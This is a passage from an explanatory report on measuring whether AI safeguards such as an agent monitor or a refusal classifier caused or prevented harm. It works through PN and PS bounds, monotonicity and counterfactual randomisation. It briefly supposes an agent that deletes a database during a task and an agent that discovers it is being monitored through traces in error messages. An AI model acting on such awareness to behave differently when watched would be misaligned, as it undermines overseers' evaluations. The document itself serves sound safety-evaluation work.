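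A much larger experiment found no such effect on average. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, and in two groups the banner also warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those explicit warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, the opposite of overconfidence, and had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The 95% confidence intervals allow only a small average harm, at most 0.03 standard deviations on the first measure and 0.12 on the second.

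Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings may offer a false sense of protection, but they didn't measure whether warnings made anyone act less cautiously. Their experiment, like any such trial, also can't show whether a warning helped some people and hurt others. So far, the reasons to doubt monotonicity for refusals and warnings are plausible mechanisms that nobody has measured well.

### Testing monotonicity with a trial and a log

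Monotonicity has a consequence that data can contradict. If the safeguard never induces harm, switching it on everywhere can only lower the harm rate, and switching it off everywhere can only raise it. The rate in live use, where some sessions have it on and others off, must lie in between:

h₁ ≤ P(harm) ≤ h₀

Suppose that in the live log, 8% of all sessions had the monitor off and ended in harm, and 4% had it on and ended in harm. Suppose also that the trial shows 10% of all sessions would end in harm if the monitor were always off. The sessions that already had it off account for 8 of those 10 percentage points, so without the monitor, harmful sessions in the monitored group would fall from 4% of all sessions to 2%. The monitor therefore induced harm in at least 2% of all sessions.

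The live rate can also be too low. In the earlier example, where users choose whether to run the monitor, it is 2.6 points below h₁.

The test works only if the trial and the log contain the same kind of session. If live tasks are more dangerous than the trial's, 12% of them could end in harm even if the monitor caused none of it. Tian and Pearl note that someone who is certain of monotonicity can use the same inequality to check whether the two sources match. An investigator who finds that the inequality is violated therefore has to compare the tasks before blaming the monitor.

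Passing the test is weak evidence for monotonicity. If a coin flip decides whether the monitor is on in live use, 7% of World B's sessions end in harm. That is well within the test's limits, even though the monitor induces harm in 4% of sessions. Examining groups within the trial can reveal more. In the earlier example, the monitor raised the harm rate of data migrations from 4% to 24%, which is enough to refute monotonicity.

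### Independence

Under independence, how a session would end without the safeguard carries no information about how it would end with it. The prevented share is then a product:

p = h₀ × (1 − h₁) = 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.096

The probability of necessity (PN) is 0.96 and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.10. The monitor would also cause harm in 3.6% of sessions, accounting for nine in ten of the harms that occurred with it on.

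Any pair of harm rates is compatible with independence, so a trial's two rates can't refute it. But independence is hard to believe for a monitor, because some tasks are riskier than others whether or not the monitor is on. Correcting a spelling mistake is safe either way, while following a vague instruction to clean up a production server is risky either way. Under independence, the monitor would have to cause damage in 4% of the sessions that would be safe without it, the same rate at which it fails to prevent damage in the others.

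Some statisticians therefore assume independence only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. In the running example, assuming independence separately within flagged and unflagged sessions lowers PN only to 0.92. If the monitor has no effect on unflagged sessions, analysts need to assume independence only among the flagged ones. The monitor then prevents harm in 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of flagged sessions, or about 6.5% of all sessions, and PN falls to 0.65. Most of the drop in PN comes from the assumption about unflagged sessions.

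### Stating a correlation

Analysts can also state how strongly the two outcomes are related and show how the answer depends on it. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use the correlation ρ between the outcomes for this purpose. It is positive if sessions that would be harmful under one setting tend to be harmful under the other. The prevented share is

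p = h₀(1 − h₁) − ρ√(h₀(1 − h₀)h₁(1 − h₁)),

which in the running example comes to 0.096 − 0.0588ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Prevented | Induced | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 (World B) | 10% | 4% | 1 | 0.104 |
| 0 (independence) | 9.6% | 3.6% | 0.96 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 0.84 | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 7.2% | 1.2% | 0.72 | 0.076 |
| 0.61 (monotonicity, World A) | 6% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.063 |

No value outside this range fits the harm rates, so assuming a correlation of 0.8 would contradict the trial. A live log can narrow the range further. The log with 12% harm implies at least 2% induced harms, so ρ can be at most 0.27.

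Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that ρ is not negative, because a patient's underlying health affects the outcome with and without treatment. Task difficulty plays a similar role for an agent. In the running example, the assumption lowers the upper limit on PN only from 1 to 0.96. It narrows the range more when both outcomes are common. In the cell culture task of Hong and colleagues' biology trial, it lowers the upper limit on the share of participants who would succeed only with the model, from 44.7% to 30.8%.

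A safeguard breaks the assumption if it causes damage mainly where there would have been none, as World B's monitor does. If experts think the correlation ρ is at most 0.3, they must also accept that the monitor induces harm in at least 1.8% of sessions, even though it lowers the overall rate.

Some analysts instead specify an odds ratio, which Wu and Wang list as an alternative. In terms of the response types, the ratio is (e × n) / (p × i). It equals 1 under independence and grows without limit as induced harms disappear. An odds ratio of 10 gives a PN of 0.81, and even a ratio of 100 gives 0.65. Monotonicity is therefore a stronger assumption than a close relationship between the two outcomes.

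*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows that comparisons of harm can be intransitive even if we assume positively correlated ranks. A company comparing safeguards A, B and C might find that A counts as less harmful than B, and B as less harmful than C, but A does not count as less harmful than C.

### Rank preservation for harms of different sizes

When harms vary in size, monotonicity generally no longer gives a single answer. Rank preservation is a stronger assumption for such cases. It means that every session keeps its place in the order of losses when the setting changes, so the session with the 50th-largest loss with the monitor off would also have the 50th-largest with it on. A session that lost y with the monitor off would then have lost

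F₁⁻¹(F₀(y))

with it on, where F₀ and F₁ give the share of sessions that lose no more than a given amount under each setting. If the log records only whether harm occurred, and the monitor lowers the harm rate, rank preservation amounts to monotonicity. PN is again 0.60.

Results for separate groups in a trial can refute rank preservation, but the overall results can't, because analysts can match any two distributions by rank. For example, if the median loss is higher for migrations than for refunds with the monitor off, but lower with it on, some sessions must have changed rank.

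Many safeguards violate rank preservation because they are designed to target the worst actions. Suppose that with the monitor off, 6% of sessions lose $10,000 and 4% lose $1,000. The monitor prevents all of the larger losses and none of the smaller ones, so the same 4% still lose $1,000 with it on. This monitor never makes an outcome worse, so it satisfies monotonicity. But an analyst who matches sessions by rank would conclude that it would have reduced two thirds of the $10,000 losses to $1,000 and prevented every $1,000 loss. The analyst would then wrongly tell a customer who lost $1,000 with the monitor off that the monitor would have prevented the loss.

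Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study what it takes to settle every third-layer claim at once. One of their approaches extends rank preservation to a whole causal model by assuming that each variable increases strictly with its own background noise. This assumption might suit a chain of physical measurements, but it is hard to apply to an agent because tool calls have no natural order from low to high.

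### Combining several trials

Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, make an assumption about how several trials are related. Let a be the probability that a session that would be safe without the monitor ends in harm with it. Let b be the probability that a session that would be harmful without the monitor is also harmful with it. They assume that a and b are the same in every trial, while the share of dangerous sessions differs. Each trial then gives one equation:

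h₁ = a(1 − h₀) + b × h₀

Suppose the company runs a second trial with riskier tasks, in which 30% of sessions end in harm with the monitor off and 10% with it on. Together with the first trial, that gives

0.04 = 0.90a + 0.10b

0.10 = 0.70a + 0.30b

The solution is a = 0.01 and b = 0.31. PN is 1 − b = 0.69, PS in the first trial is 0.072, and the monitor induces harm in 0.9% of that trial's sessions. If each trial had 10,000 sessions, the 95% interval for PN would run from about 0.64 to 0.74. Splitting one trial in half at random wouldn't give two different equations, because both halves would have the same underlying harm rates.

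Two trials can refute the assumption only if they give impossible values for a and b. For example, a would be negative if 15% of the monitored sessions in the second trial had ended in harm. A third trial is a better test because its result can be predicted from a and b. If half of its sessions end in harm with the monitor off, 16% should end in harm with it on. Wu and Mao provide a statistical test for this comparison and caution that a trial may pass only because it has too little data to reveal a violation.

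The assumption can easily fail for safeguards. Having testers attack the system is one way to get a trial with a higher harm rate, but skilled attackers also disguise dangerous commands so that the monitor misses more of them, which raises b. The second trial needs tasks that are dangerous more often but no harder for the monitor to handle.

In *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, Shahn and Madigan (2025) apply the method to groups within one trial. Analysts can choose the groups, but a bad choice can give a misleading result. In the running example, treating flagged and unflagged sessions as two trials gives a PN of 0.85, but PN can't exceed 0.72 if the monitor affects only flagged sessions. The method fails here because the monitor stops most harms in flagged sessions and none in unflagged ones, so b differs widely between the two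 groups.

Shahn and Madigan argue that groups rarely satisfy the assumption exactly. Suppose harm requires both a destructive command and a fragile system, and the company groups sessions by how fragile the customer's system is. A session that would be safe without the monitor can't contain a destructive command if the system is fragile, but it might if the system is robust. If the monitor sometimes causes damage by interrupting destructive commands, it will damage more of such sessions on robust systems, so a differs between the groups.

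Because such violations may be small, Shahn and Madigan recommend varying a and b between groups by stated amounts to see how much the answer changes. They applied their method to a large American field experiment on mailings that encouraged people to vote. When they grouped people by sex, age or past voting, they estimated that more than 100% of those who would have voted anyway would still vote after a mailing. After they adjusted for voting history and other characteristics, the estimate was exactly 100%, which would mean the mailings deterred nobody. However, their usual confidence intervals were invalid because this estimate was at the edge of the possible range. In a simulation with 10,000 people, the standard error of the corresponding probability was about 0.07, so a 95% interval would extend about 14 percentage points in each direction.

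### Assuming that correct verdicts do no harm

An assumption about individual verdicts can replace the assumption that a safeguard never induces harm. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that has run a trial of one diagnostic model and can't repeat it for every update. The paper assumes counterfactual correctness, which means that, for the same patient, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Applied to a monitor, this assumption allows false alarms to induce harm, as when World B's monitor halts a harmless migration, but rules out harm induced by correct verdicts.

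To bound the average outcome under a new model that no trial has tested, Zhang and colleagues combine this assumption with others about how much doctors trust models of different accuracy. That average is a second-layer quantity, not a PN. The method is most useful when analysts can establish the correct verdict for every case in the trial, and it assumes that a model's prediction doesn't change which verdict is correct.

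A trial of two detectors can show that the assumption is false. Evaluators run both detectors on every session and select the sessions in which the detectors disagree. They then compare the harm rate when the correct detector was in control with the rate when the incorrect one was. As with shadow logging, the detectors must judge only what happened before either could intervene. Suppose each arm has 400 such sessions, and 8% end in harm under the correct detector but 3% under the incorrect one. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the assumption is false.

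The opposite result would not prove the assumption true, because the test compares averages and can miss correct verdicts that harm a few people. The assumption might also hold for both trialled detectors but fail for the next one. The abrupt refusals that Ni and Yang describe would violate it. A classifier may correctly judge that a user is at risk, but the refusal may leave the user worse off than if the classifier had missed the signs and the conversation had continued.

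### What to disclose with a single number

The running example has a PN of 0.60 under monotonicity, 0.69 with the second trial and 0.96 under independence. For a customer who lost data with the monitor on, the probability that the monitor caused the loss is, in the same order, 0%, 22.5% or 90%. A developer who publishes one of these figures should name the assumption behind it and give the range without that assumption.

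The developer should also state what counts as harm, because a narrow definition can make monotonicity true while excluding the harms a safeguard is most likely to cause. It should explain how the safeguard could violate the assumption and how it looked for such cases. If it tested several assumptions, it should report all the results. Wu and Mao note that their confidence intervals don't account for analysts who use the test to decide whether to report an estimate.

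For the running example, an adequate disclosure might read: "The monitor would have averted at least 60% of the data losses that occurred without it. The figure is exactly 60% if the monitor never causes a loss, but it might cause one by interrupting a migration. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as 100%, and the monitor could have caused anywhere from none to all of the losses that occurred while it was on."

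## What can be learned by randomising one pathway at a time?

An ordinary trial switches the whole safeguard on or off, so everything that responds to the safeguard receives the same setting. In counterfactual randomisation, experimenters randomise only the value of a variable that one downstream component receives, leaving the variable's natural value and its other effects unchanged. They can then observe combinations of settings that never occur in an ordinary trial, which lets them settle some third-layer claims without assuming how a session's two outcomes are related.

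### The traffic camera

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, explain the method with an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. An auditor suspects that the system penalises cars of certain colours. It might respond to the colour itself, perhaps because colour and speeding were correlated in its training data. Colour might also affect how fast a car goes, because pedestrians and other drivers react to, say, a red car. The auditor is worried only about the system's direct response to colour.

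The natural direct effect isolates this response. Here, it is the change in the ticket rate if blue cars looked red to the system but kept the speeds they have as blue cars.

Randomly assigning red and blue cars to drivers doesn't measure this, because it may change the cars' speeds as well as their appearance. The auditor could try to calculate the answer from the ticket rates at each speed, but the calculation fails if something hidden affects both speed and tickets. In the example, unlabelled road obstacles do so because they affect how people drive and also appear in the footage as artefacts.

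The auditor therefore edits the footage:

1. The auditor takes footage of cars that really are blue, recolours a random selection of them red, and records how many of those get a ticket.
2. These cars were blue on the road, so they have the speeds of blue cars. Any obstacle that affected a car's speed is still in the footage that the system judges.
3. The example assumes that no hidden cause links a driver's choice of colour with speed or tickets. Drivers of blue cars therefore represent all drivers, and the recorded rate is the one that would result if everyone drove a blue car that looked red to the system.
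4. Subtracting the ticket rate for blue cars that look blue gives the natural direct effect.

The method works only if the pixels convey the car's colour to the system and the editing changes nothing else. Raghavan and Bareinboim call the pixel values a counterfactual mediator, a variable that carries information about colour to the system. If recolouring left traces in the video that made a ticket more likely, the auditor would mistake the effect of editing for an effect of colour.

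### A safeguard that works by two routes

A monitor can also work by two routes. It blocks dangerous commands, and users who know about it may write more careful instructions. A company might want to know how much the blocking would achieve by itself, for example because it expects users to start ignoring the notice about the monitor.

In an earlier version of the running example, careless sessions fell from 20% with the monitor off to 10% with it on, and blocking alone appeared to lower the harm rate from 10% to 6%. Suppose the user is the one being careless. The 6% figure relies on the assumption that no hidden cause, such as task difficulty, affects both behaviour and harm.

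With such a hidden cause, an ordinary trial can't answer the question. In at least 10% of sessions, the user is careless without the notice but careful with it. The trial never shows what happens when these users are careless while the monitor is blocking, because it always introduces the notice and the blocking together.

The company can separate them by independently randomising, in each session, whether the user sees the notice and whether the monitor can block anything. Suppose the harm rates are as follows.

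| | Blocking off | Blocking on |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 10% | 7% |
| Notice | 6% | 4% |

An ordinary trial would produce only the 10% and the 4%. The company can answer its question using the sessions with blocking but no notice. Users in these sessions see no notice, so they behave as they would with the safeguard off, and the monitor then acts on what those same users did. The company doesn't need to measure task difficulty, because each session's task is equally difficult when the user writes the instructions and when the monitor responds. Since coin flips decided the settings, these sessions are also a fair sample of all sessions.

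The natural direct effect of the safeguard is therefore a reduction of 3 percentage points, from 10% to 7%. The other 3 points of the total reduction come from users being more careful. The calculation that left out difficulty attributed 4 points to blocking, which was too high because, in this example, the users who respond to the notice tend to have tasks on which the monitor misses more of the damage.

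The share of the benefit attributed to each change also depends on which comes first, because the notice lowers the harm rate by 4 points without blocking but by only 3 points with it. A developer who says that the notice accounts for a certain share of the benefit should therefore specify the comparison. Estimating the natural direct effect requires only the two groups without a notice, so the company can leave out the group whose users see a notice about blocking that isn't happening.

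This experiment produces the same data as an ordinary trial of two safeguards, a notice and a block. Raghavan and Bareinboim's derivation for the traffic camera also starts from a quantity that they label as estimable from second-layer data. To turn the result into a third-layer claim about one safeguard, the company must assume that users learn about the safeguard only from the notice.

The company can partly test this assumption. Without the notice, 20% of users should be careless whether blocking is on or off. If fewer are careless with blocking on, some users have probably discovered the blocking. Users will almost certainly discover it in long sessions, because a user whose command fails has reason to suspect a monitor. The method is therefore easier to apply to single requests than to a day's work with an agent.

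### Recording a choice before overriding it

Counterfactual randomisation goes back to *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), which describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Which machine a player will choose depends only on whether the player is drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking. The casino knows this and sets the machines to pay less to players who make the predicted choice.

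Government inspectors send players to machines at random and find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. Players who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time on either machine. Neither result shows a player how to do better. But an experimenter can stop players who are about to play, record which machine they intended to use, and then randomise which one they use. With the payout rates in the example, players win 15% of the time on the machine they intended to use and 45% of the time on the other.

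A company can do the same with the operators who decide when to use a monitor. The company records each operator's choice, then turns the monitor on or off at random. The sessions where the operator chose to use the monitor but it was off show how often such sessions end in harm without it.

If the monitor can only be on or off, a trial and a live log already give this rate by subtraction, as in the earlier example of a company that monitors its riskiest sessions. But this works only if the trial and the log contain the same kind of session. Recording the choice removes that requirement, because the choice and the randomised outcome then come from the same session.

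With three settings, subtraction may not be enough. Suppose operators can leave the monitor off, have it warn a human or have it block. Together, a trial and a log show how much harm would remain under blocking across all the sessions for which operators didn't choose it. They don't show how that harm divides between sessions where operators chose off and sessions where they chose a warning. Recording operators' choices before randomising the setting makes it possible to measure the harm in each group.

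### Which claims can an experiment sample?

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realisable if an experimenter can draw samples from it directly through some sequence of physical actions. The actions are selecting a unit (here, a session), measuring its variables, and randomising a variable, either for everything downstream of it or for one downstream component at a time. Whether a distribution is realisable depends on the causal diagram and on which of these actions the experimenter can perform.

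The central premise is that a unit can physically undergo a given causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back to the same moment and not take it. Even if an antidote reversed the drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second test would in effect be a test of a different patient. Software agents are a possible exception, since developers can restore them to an earlier state and rerun them.

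The premise allows several randomisations of one variable in the same session, provided that each randomisation affects a different mechanism. The notice affects how the user writes instructions, and the block affects what happens to the resulting commands, so the company can set them differently. But the company can't observe the same commands both blocked and allowed.

This gives a simple test of whether a claim is realisable when an experimenter can intervene on every arrow in the diagram. The experimenter lists every variable the claim depends on and the setting under which the claim requires it. The claim is realisable if no variable appears under two different settings.

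The claim about blocking without a notice passes, because it requires the user's behaviour only with the safeguard off and harm only with blocking on. The prevented share, PN and PS all fail, whether the setting was chosen by a person or at random, because each requires the harm outcome of the same session with the monitor both on and off. Raghavan and Bareinboim thus derive Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference from their premise rather than assuming it.

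An intermediate step can also make a claim unrealisable. Suppose a safety instruction changes the draft a model writes, and both a filter and a human reviewer read the draft. The claim is about how often the filter would pass the draft written with the instruction while the reviewer would reject the draft written without it. Experimenters can show the filter and the reviewer different texts, but the claim involves two drafts from the same session, and the model writes only one. If the instruction instead went directly to the filter and the reviewer, experimenters could give it to one and withhold it from the other.

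In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) divide the region between the second and third layers by what such experiments can establish.

| Layer | What experimenters do | Example for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Replace the setting for the whole session | Harm with the monitor on |
| 2.25 | Record the natural setting, then give every component the same assigned setting | Harm with the monitor off when the operator would have switched it on |
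| 2.5 | Give different components different settings | Harm with blocking on when users behave as if the safeguard were off |
| Rest of the third | No experiment can sample these claims | Harm with the monitor off and safety with it on, in the same session |

Each layer includes the ones above it in the table. Yang and Bareinboim draw these boundaries partly to show which causal assumptions an experiment could refute. The assumption that a user's behaviour is unrelated to harm under a mixed setting has consequences within Layer 2.5, so the two-coin trial can contradict it. In the example, the trial found 7% harm instead of the 6% that the assumption predicted. No experiment can directly measure how often sessions violate monotonicity.

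### The limit on exact answers

Data from an experiment can sometimes be used to calculate the probability of a counterfactual claim that the experiment does not sample directly. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm, CTFIDU+, that determines when this is possible. It extends the CTFID algorithm of Correa and colleagues by accepting data from counterfactual randomisation as well as from logs and ordinary trials.

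Like CTFID, it splits the claim into parts that share no hidden causes and looks for each part in the available data. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that it is also complete.

They then examine the limits of such calculations. In each lower layer, some claims are identifiable from data in the layers below, given a suitable diagram. For example, an ordinary log can establish the effect of a safeguard if no hidden cause affects both the safeguard's setting and harm. But their theorem shows that no claim beyond Layer 2.5 is identifiable from data within that layer, whatever the diagram.

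The proof follows from the test for realisability. A claim beyond Layer 2.5 involves the values some variable would take under two different settings. Both versions of the variable depend on the same background noise, so the algorithm can't put them into separate parts. No experiment can supply data with both versions either, because a session goes through each mechanism only once. The algorithm therefore fails. Because it is complete, any other method that relies only on the diagram would also fail.

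PN, PS and the prevented share are beyond this limit, so randomising more pathways will never be enough to identify them. The theorem applies to analyses that assume only a causal diagram. Assuming monotonicity or a stated correlation as well can still give a single number, because each adds information that the diagram doesn't contain.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which combining a trial with a live log gave a PN of exactly 1. The theorem concerns formulas that work in general, and Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that every possible combination of outcomes has positive probability. In the example, none of the sessions with the monitor off would have ended in harm with it on. The data happened to fall at an extreme where the upper and lower bounds meet.

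The theorem also implies that any identifiable claim is realisable in principle, though an analyst may not need to run the corresponding experiment. For example, if no hidden factor affected both how users behaved and whether harm occurred, an ordinary trial would be enough to calculate the harm rate with blocking but no notice.

### How much do the extra data narrow the range?

Even when PN isn't identifiable, recording operators' choices before randomising the setting can narrow its bounds. Suppose operators leave the monitor off in 20% of live sessions, set it to warn in 30% and set it to block in 50%. In 6% of all sessions, the monitor is off and harm occurs, and in 2% it is set to block and harm occurs. A trial shows that 4% of sessions would end in harm if the monitor were set to block in all of them.

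The sessions without blocking would therefore contribute 2 of those 4 percentage points. At one extreme, all of that harm would occur in the sessions that had the monitor off and ended in harm, and blocking would have averted only 4 of their 6 points. PN is therefore between 0.67 and 1. If the company records operators' choices and finds that the sessions they would have left unmonitored contribute only 0.5 points of harm under blocking, PN is at least 5.5/6, or 0.92. If those sessions contributed the full 2 points, the extra experiment wouldn't raise the lower limit.

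Raghavan and Bareinboim derive general formulas for these limits and prove that the new range is never wider than the one they calculate from a trial and a log. But their comparison exaggerates the gain, because their formula for the older limits, which they describe as tight, leaves out how often harm occurred in logged sessions that already had the setting in question. In the example where a trial and a log gave a PN of exactly 1, that formula gives a lower limit of only 0.33. For a safeguard with just two settings, the new limits are identical to those Tian and Pearl published in 2000, which require only a trial and a log.

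Counterfactual randomisation can narrow the range of possible answers when there are more than two settings. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a version of the traffic example with three car colours and hidden causes of both colour and tickets. They generated five causal models at random and drew 10,000 samples for each type of data. One question, which has the same form as PS, was how often a car that got no ticket would have got one in a different colour. Counterfactual randomisation narrowed the range for this question in all five models, but not to a single value. For the ticket rate needed to calculate the natural direct effect, the range narrowed to the true value.

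A second simulation concerns an addiction treatment programme in which an officer with poor judgement decides who gets counselling. With counselling, 65% of the people the officer would have turned away recover, compared with 15% of those the officer would have selected. Raghavan and Bareinboim assign a value to each response type and calculate the average benefit of counselling. Using a trial and a log, they find that the benefit for the whole population is between −1.3 and 1.6. Because this range includes zero, it doesn't show whether to offer counselling to everyone. When they separate people by the officer's intended decision, the benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6 for those the officer would have turned away, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for the others. The programme should therefore counsel only the people the officer would have turned away.

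The extra data don't narrow the range for the population average here, because weighting the two new ranges by group size gives roughly the original range. With only two treatments, each group's recovery rates can also be calculated from the trial and the log by subtraction. The improvement comes from recording the officer's intention before each decision, which lets the programme treat the two groups differently. A company could likewise find that its monitor helps mainly in sessions where operators would leave it off.

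### Where can evaluators intervene in an AI system?

Evaluators can use counterfactual randomisation where a component receives information through a channel they can change separately, or where they can record a decision before it takes effect. Many AI products have such points because their parts exchange text, scores and settings.

| Part of the system | Possible intervention | What could go wrong |
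|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Randomise the notice separately from the blocking | Users discover the monitor when it blocks something |
| Instructions to an agent | Randomise whether they mention monitoring, separately from the monitor itself | The agent finds traces of the monitor in error messages or files |
| Request read by both a model and a filter | Give the filter an edited copy | The edit changes more than the intended feature |
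| Detector's verdict | Send one verdict to the blocking mechanism and another to a human reviewer | The reviewer can see whether the action went ahead |
| Operator's choice of setting | Record the choice, then randomise the setting | Operators choose carelessly because they know a coin will decide |

In an example from Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2025 paper, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. It wants to know whether an applicant who was admitted but refused aid would still have been refused aid had they been of another race. If only the name on a CV reveals the applicant's race, the college can give the two models copies of the same CV with different names. In a simulation of 1,000 classifiers trained to satisfy fairness measures from ordinary experiments, nearly half still had a gap of more than 5 percentage points on the measure the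 college cared about. Classifiers trained with data from the separate randomisation nearly always met the requirement.

Evaluators could test two safeguards in the same way if both read a user's stated profession. They could give one safeguard the original profession and the other a different one, then measure how often the first allows a request that the second refuses. This would work even if hidden features of the request affected both decisions.

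Randomising one pathway at a time is much harder inside a single model. A language model may use the same prompt to judge whether a request is dangerous and to write its answer, so changing the prompt changes both. Safety training poses a similar problem, because it may alter a model's willingness to help and its ability to help through the same weights. Comparing the model before and after training gives the total effect, but evaluators cannot turn on one part of the training at a time.

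In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study how an agent should choose among such interventions, and they require analysts to state which ones their system permits. They point out that an experiment may be impossible to run even when the counterfactual is mathematically well defined. A developer that reports the effect of blocking alone should therefore describe which channel it randomised and how it checked that users could not learn about the monitor another way.

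## Is there a fact about what a randomly sampling system would have done?

The four response types depend on each session having a fixed outcome for each setting before the safeguard acts. A language model's sessions may not have such fixed outcomes, because at each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and code called the sampler draws one at random. An agent given the same task twice, with the monitor off both times, may delete a database on one attempt but not the other.

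Suppose the same agent attempts the same task in all 10,000 sessions of the running example, with a 10% risk of harm when the monitor is off and a 4% risk when it is on. A customer who lost data with the monitor off wants to know whether the monitor would have prevented the loss. If turning it on would have meant a new random draw, the probability that it would have prevented the loss is 0.96. If the agent would have had the same luck in some sense, the probability might be 0.60 or 1. The trial data are the same in every case, so it is fair to doubt that the customer's question has a factual answer.

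### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

*Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) objects that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise or check analysts' assumptions about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) instead presents causal inference as "assisted decision-making", which asks how someone facing a decision can use data collected elsewhere. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) finds this framework compatible in many respects with causal diagrams.

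Explaining a past event without counterfactuals is harder. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, treat the two tasks as distinct problems. Dawid had already accepted in 2000 that counterfactuals are relevant to explaining the past, but warned that the answer may stay ambiguous even without statistical uncertainty. Worlds A and B are an example.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that an untestable assumption does no harm if the conclusion that depends on it has no practical consequences. If the conclusion does have consequences, people can test the assumption by seeing whether decisions based on it turn out well. In one of his examples, a person's headache has gone after they took aspirin, and they wonder whether the aspirin was the reason. Pearl interprets this as a prediction about the person's next headache, which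 researchers could test by following the same people through many headaches, provided that the people don't change in the meantime.

The dilemma does not cover decisions that nobody can check afterwards. If a court orders a company to compensate the customer, the ruling has consequences, but no later event will show whether the monitor would have saved the data.

Pearl's repeated trial can still show whether an agent's outcomes are fixed for each task or depend on chance. Evaluators could take the tasks that ended in harm with the monitor off and repeat each one many times with it on. In World A, if response types persist, 60% of these tasks would end safely every time and 40% would end in harm every time. If all sessions are alike, each task would end in harm about 4% of the time. But if outcomes depend on chance, each repeat is a new draw, so none shows how the customer's own session would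 have ended with the monitor on.

Pearl also defended fixed responses against the charge of fatalism. On a view he traces to Laplace, everyday randomness only reflects our ignorance of the conditions. All the conditions before and after the treatment together determine how a patient responds, which doesn't mean the patient is doomed to respond in a certain way. This describes software better than it describes patients. Computers usually generate random numbers with a deterministic program, so anyone who knows the program's state can work out the next numbers.

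De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, agrees with Dawid that many counterfactual claims are untestable, but thinks analysts should state them openly as choices rather than avoid them. In De Lara's example, Alice receives a dose of 4 in a trial and has a health score of 5. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, Alice would have scored 6.9 with a dose of 6. If the ranks reverse between those two doses, Alice would have scored 12.6. Both models predict the same trial results. De Lara therefore separates the distribution of outcomes at each dose, which experiments can test, from the rule that links one dose to another, which analysts have to choose.

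### Models with irreducible chance

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (November 2026), David Watson and Sander Beckers drop Laplace's assumption. They replace the equations of an ordinary structural causal model with a probability for each outcome given all of its causes. They assume the model includes every cause, so any remaining variation is pure chance.

Under their rule for counterfactuals, an outcome stays the same if the hypothetical change leaves all of its causes as they were. If the change alters a cause, the outcome is drawn again at random with the new probabilities, and the original outcome provides no further evidence about the new one.

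For the monitor, let b be the probability of harm with the monitor off in a certain kind of session, and c the probability with it on. A session of this kind would be harmful without the monitor and safe with it with probability b(1 − c). The average over all kinds of session is the prevented share:

p = h₀(1 − h₁) − Cov(b, c)

The covariance, Cov(b, c), is positive if sessions that are riskier with the monitor off also tend to be riskier with it on. If all sessions are alike, the covariance is zero, so p is 0.096 and PN is 0.96. Assuming independence gives the same figures, but here they follow from the account of chance.

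The table shows three sets of sessions that would all produce harm rates of 10% and 4% in a trial.

| Sessions | Risk with monitor off | Risk with monitor on | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 10% | 4% | 0.96 |
| One tenth risky, the rest ordinary | 55% if risky, 5% if ordinary | 22% if risky, 2% if ordinary | 0.87 |
| Outcomes fixed, and the monitor never induces harm | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 0.60 |

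PN therefore depends on how much chance remains once analysts have listed all the causes, and the trial's harm rates can't show this.

The account gives awkward results for safeguards that do nothing. Suppose 10% of sessions end in harm whether a monitor is on or off. If all sessions are alike, PN is 0.90, because a second draw would avoid harm 90% of the time. The monitor would count as preventing harm in 9% of sessions and causing it in another 9%. If an analyst discovered that the monitor was unplugged and removed it from the list of causes, PN would fall from 0.90 to zero.

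Chance also affects the decision rule with a harm-aversion coefficient. If all sessions in the running example are alike, the monitor prevents harm in 9.6% of them and induces it in 3.6%. With λ = 2, the rule would leave the monitor off, even though using it lowers the risk in every session from 10% to 4%. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that a coefficient chosen with fixed response types in mind is too demanding when outcomes are random, and suggest basing it on the harms that an ineffective treatment would induce by chance.

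### What assumptions about chance add

Allowing for chance does not by itself change any of the bounds. Watson and Beckers prove that models with irreducible chance and models without it can produce exactly the same joint distributions of the setting and the two potential outcomes. Any model with chance can be turned into a deterministic one by adding a hidden type for each of the eight combinations, with a frequency equal to that combination's probability. Conversely, a deterministic model is a model with chance in which every probability is 0 or 1. In the running example, PN is therefore still between 0.60 and 1, whether or not sessions have fixed outcomes.

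Analysts can add different assumptions when a model is nondeterministic. Watson and Beckers study three that deterministic models either can't express or can express only in an extreme form.

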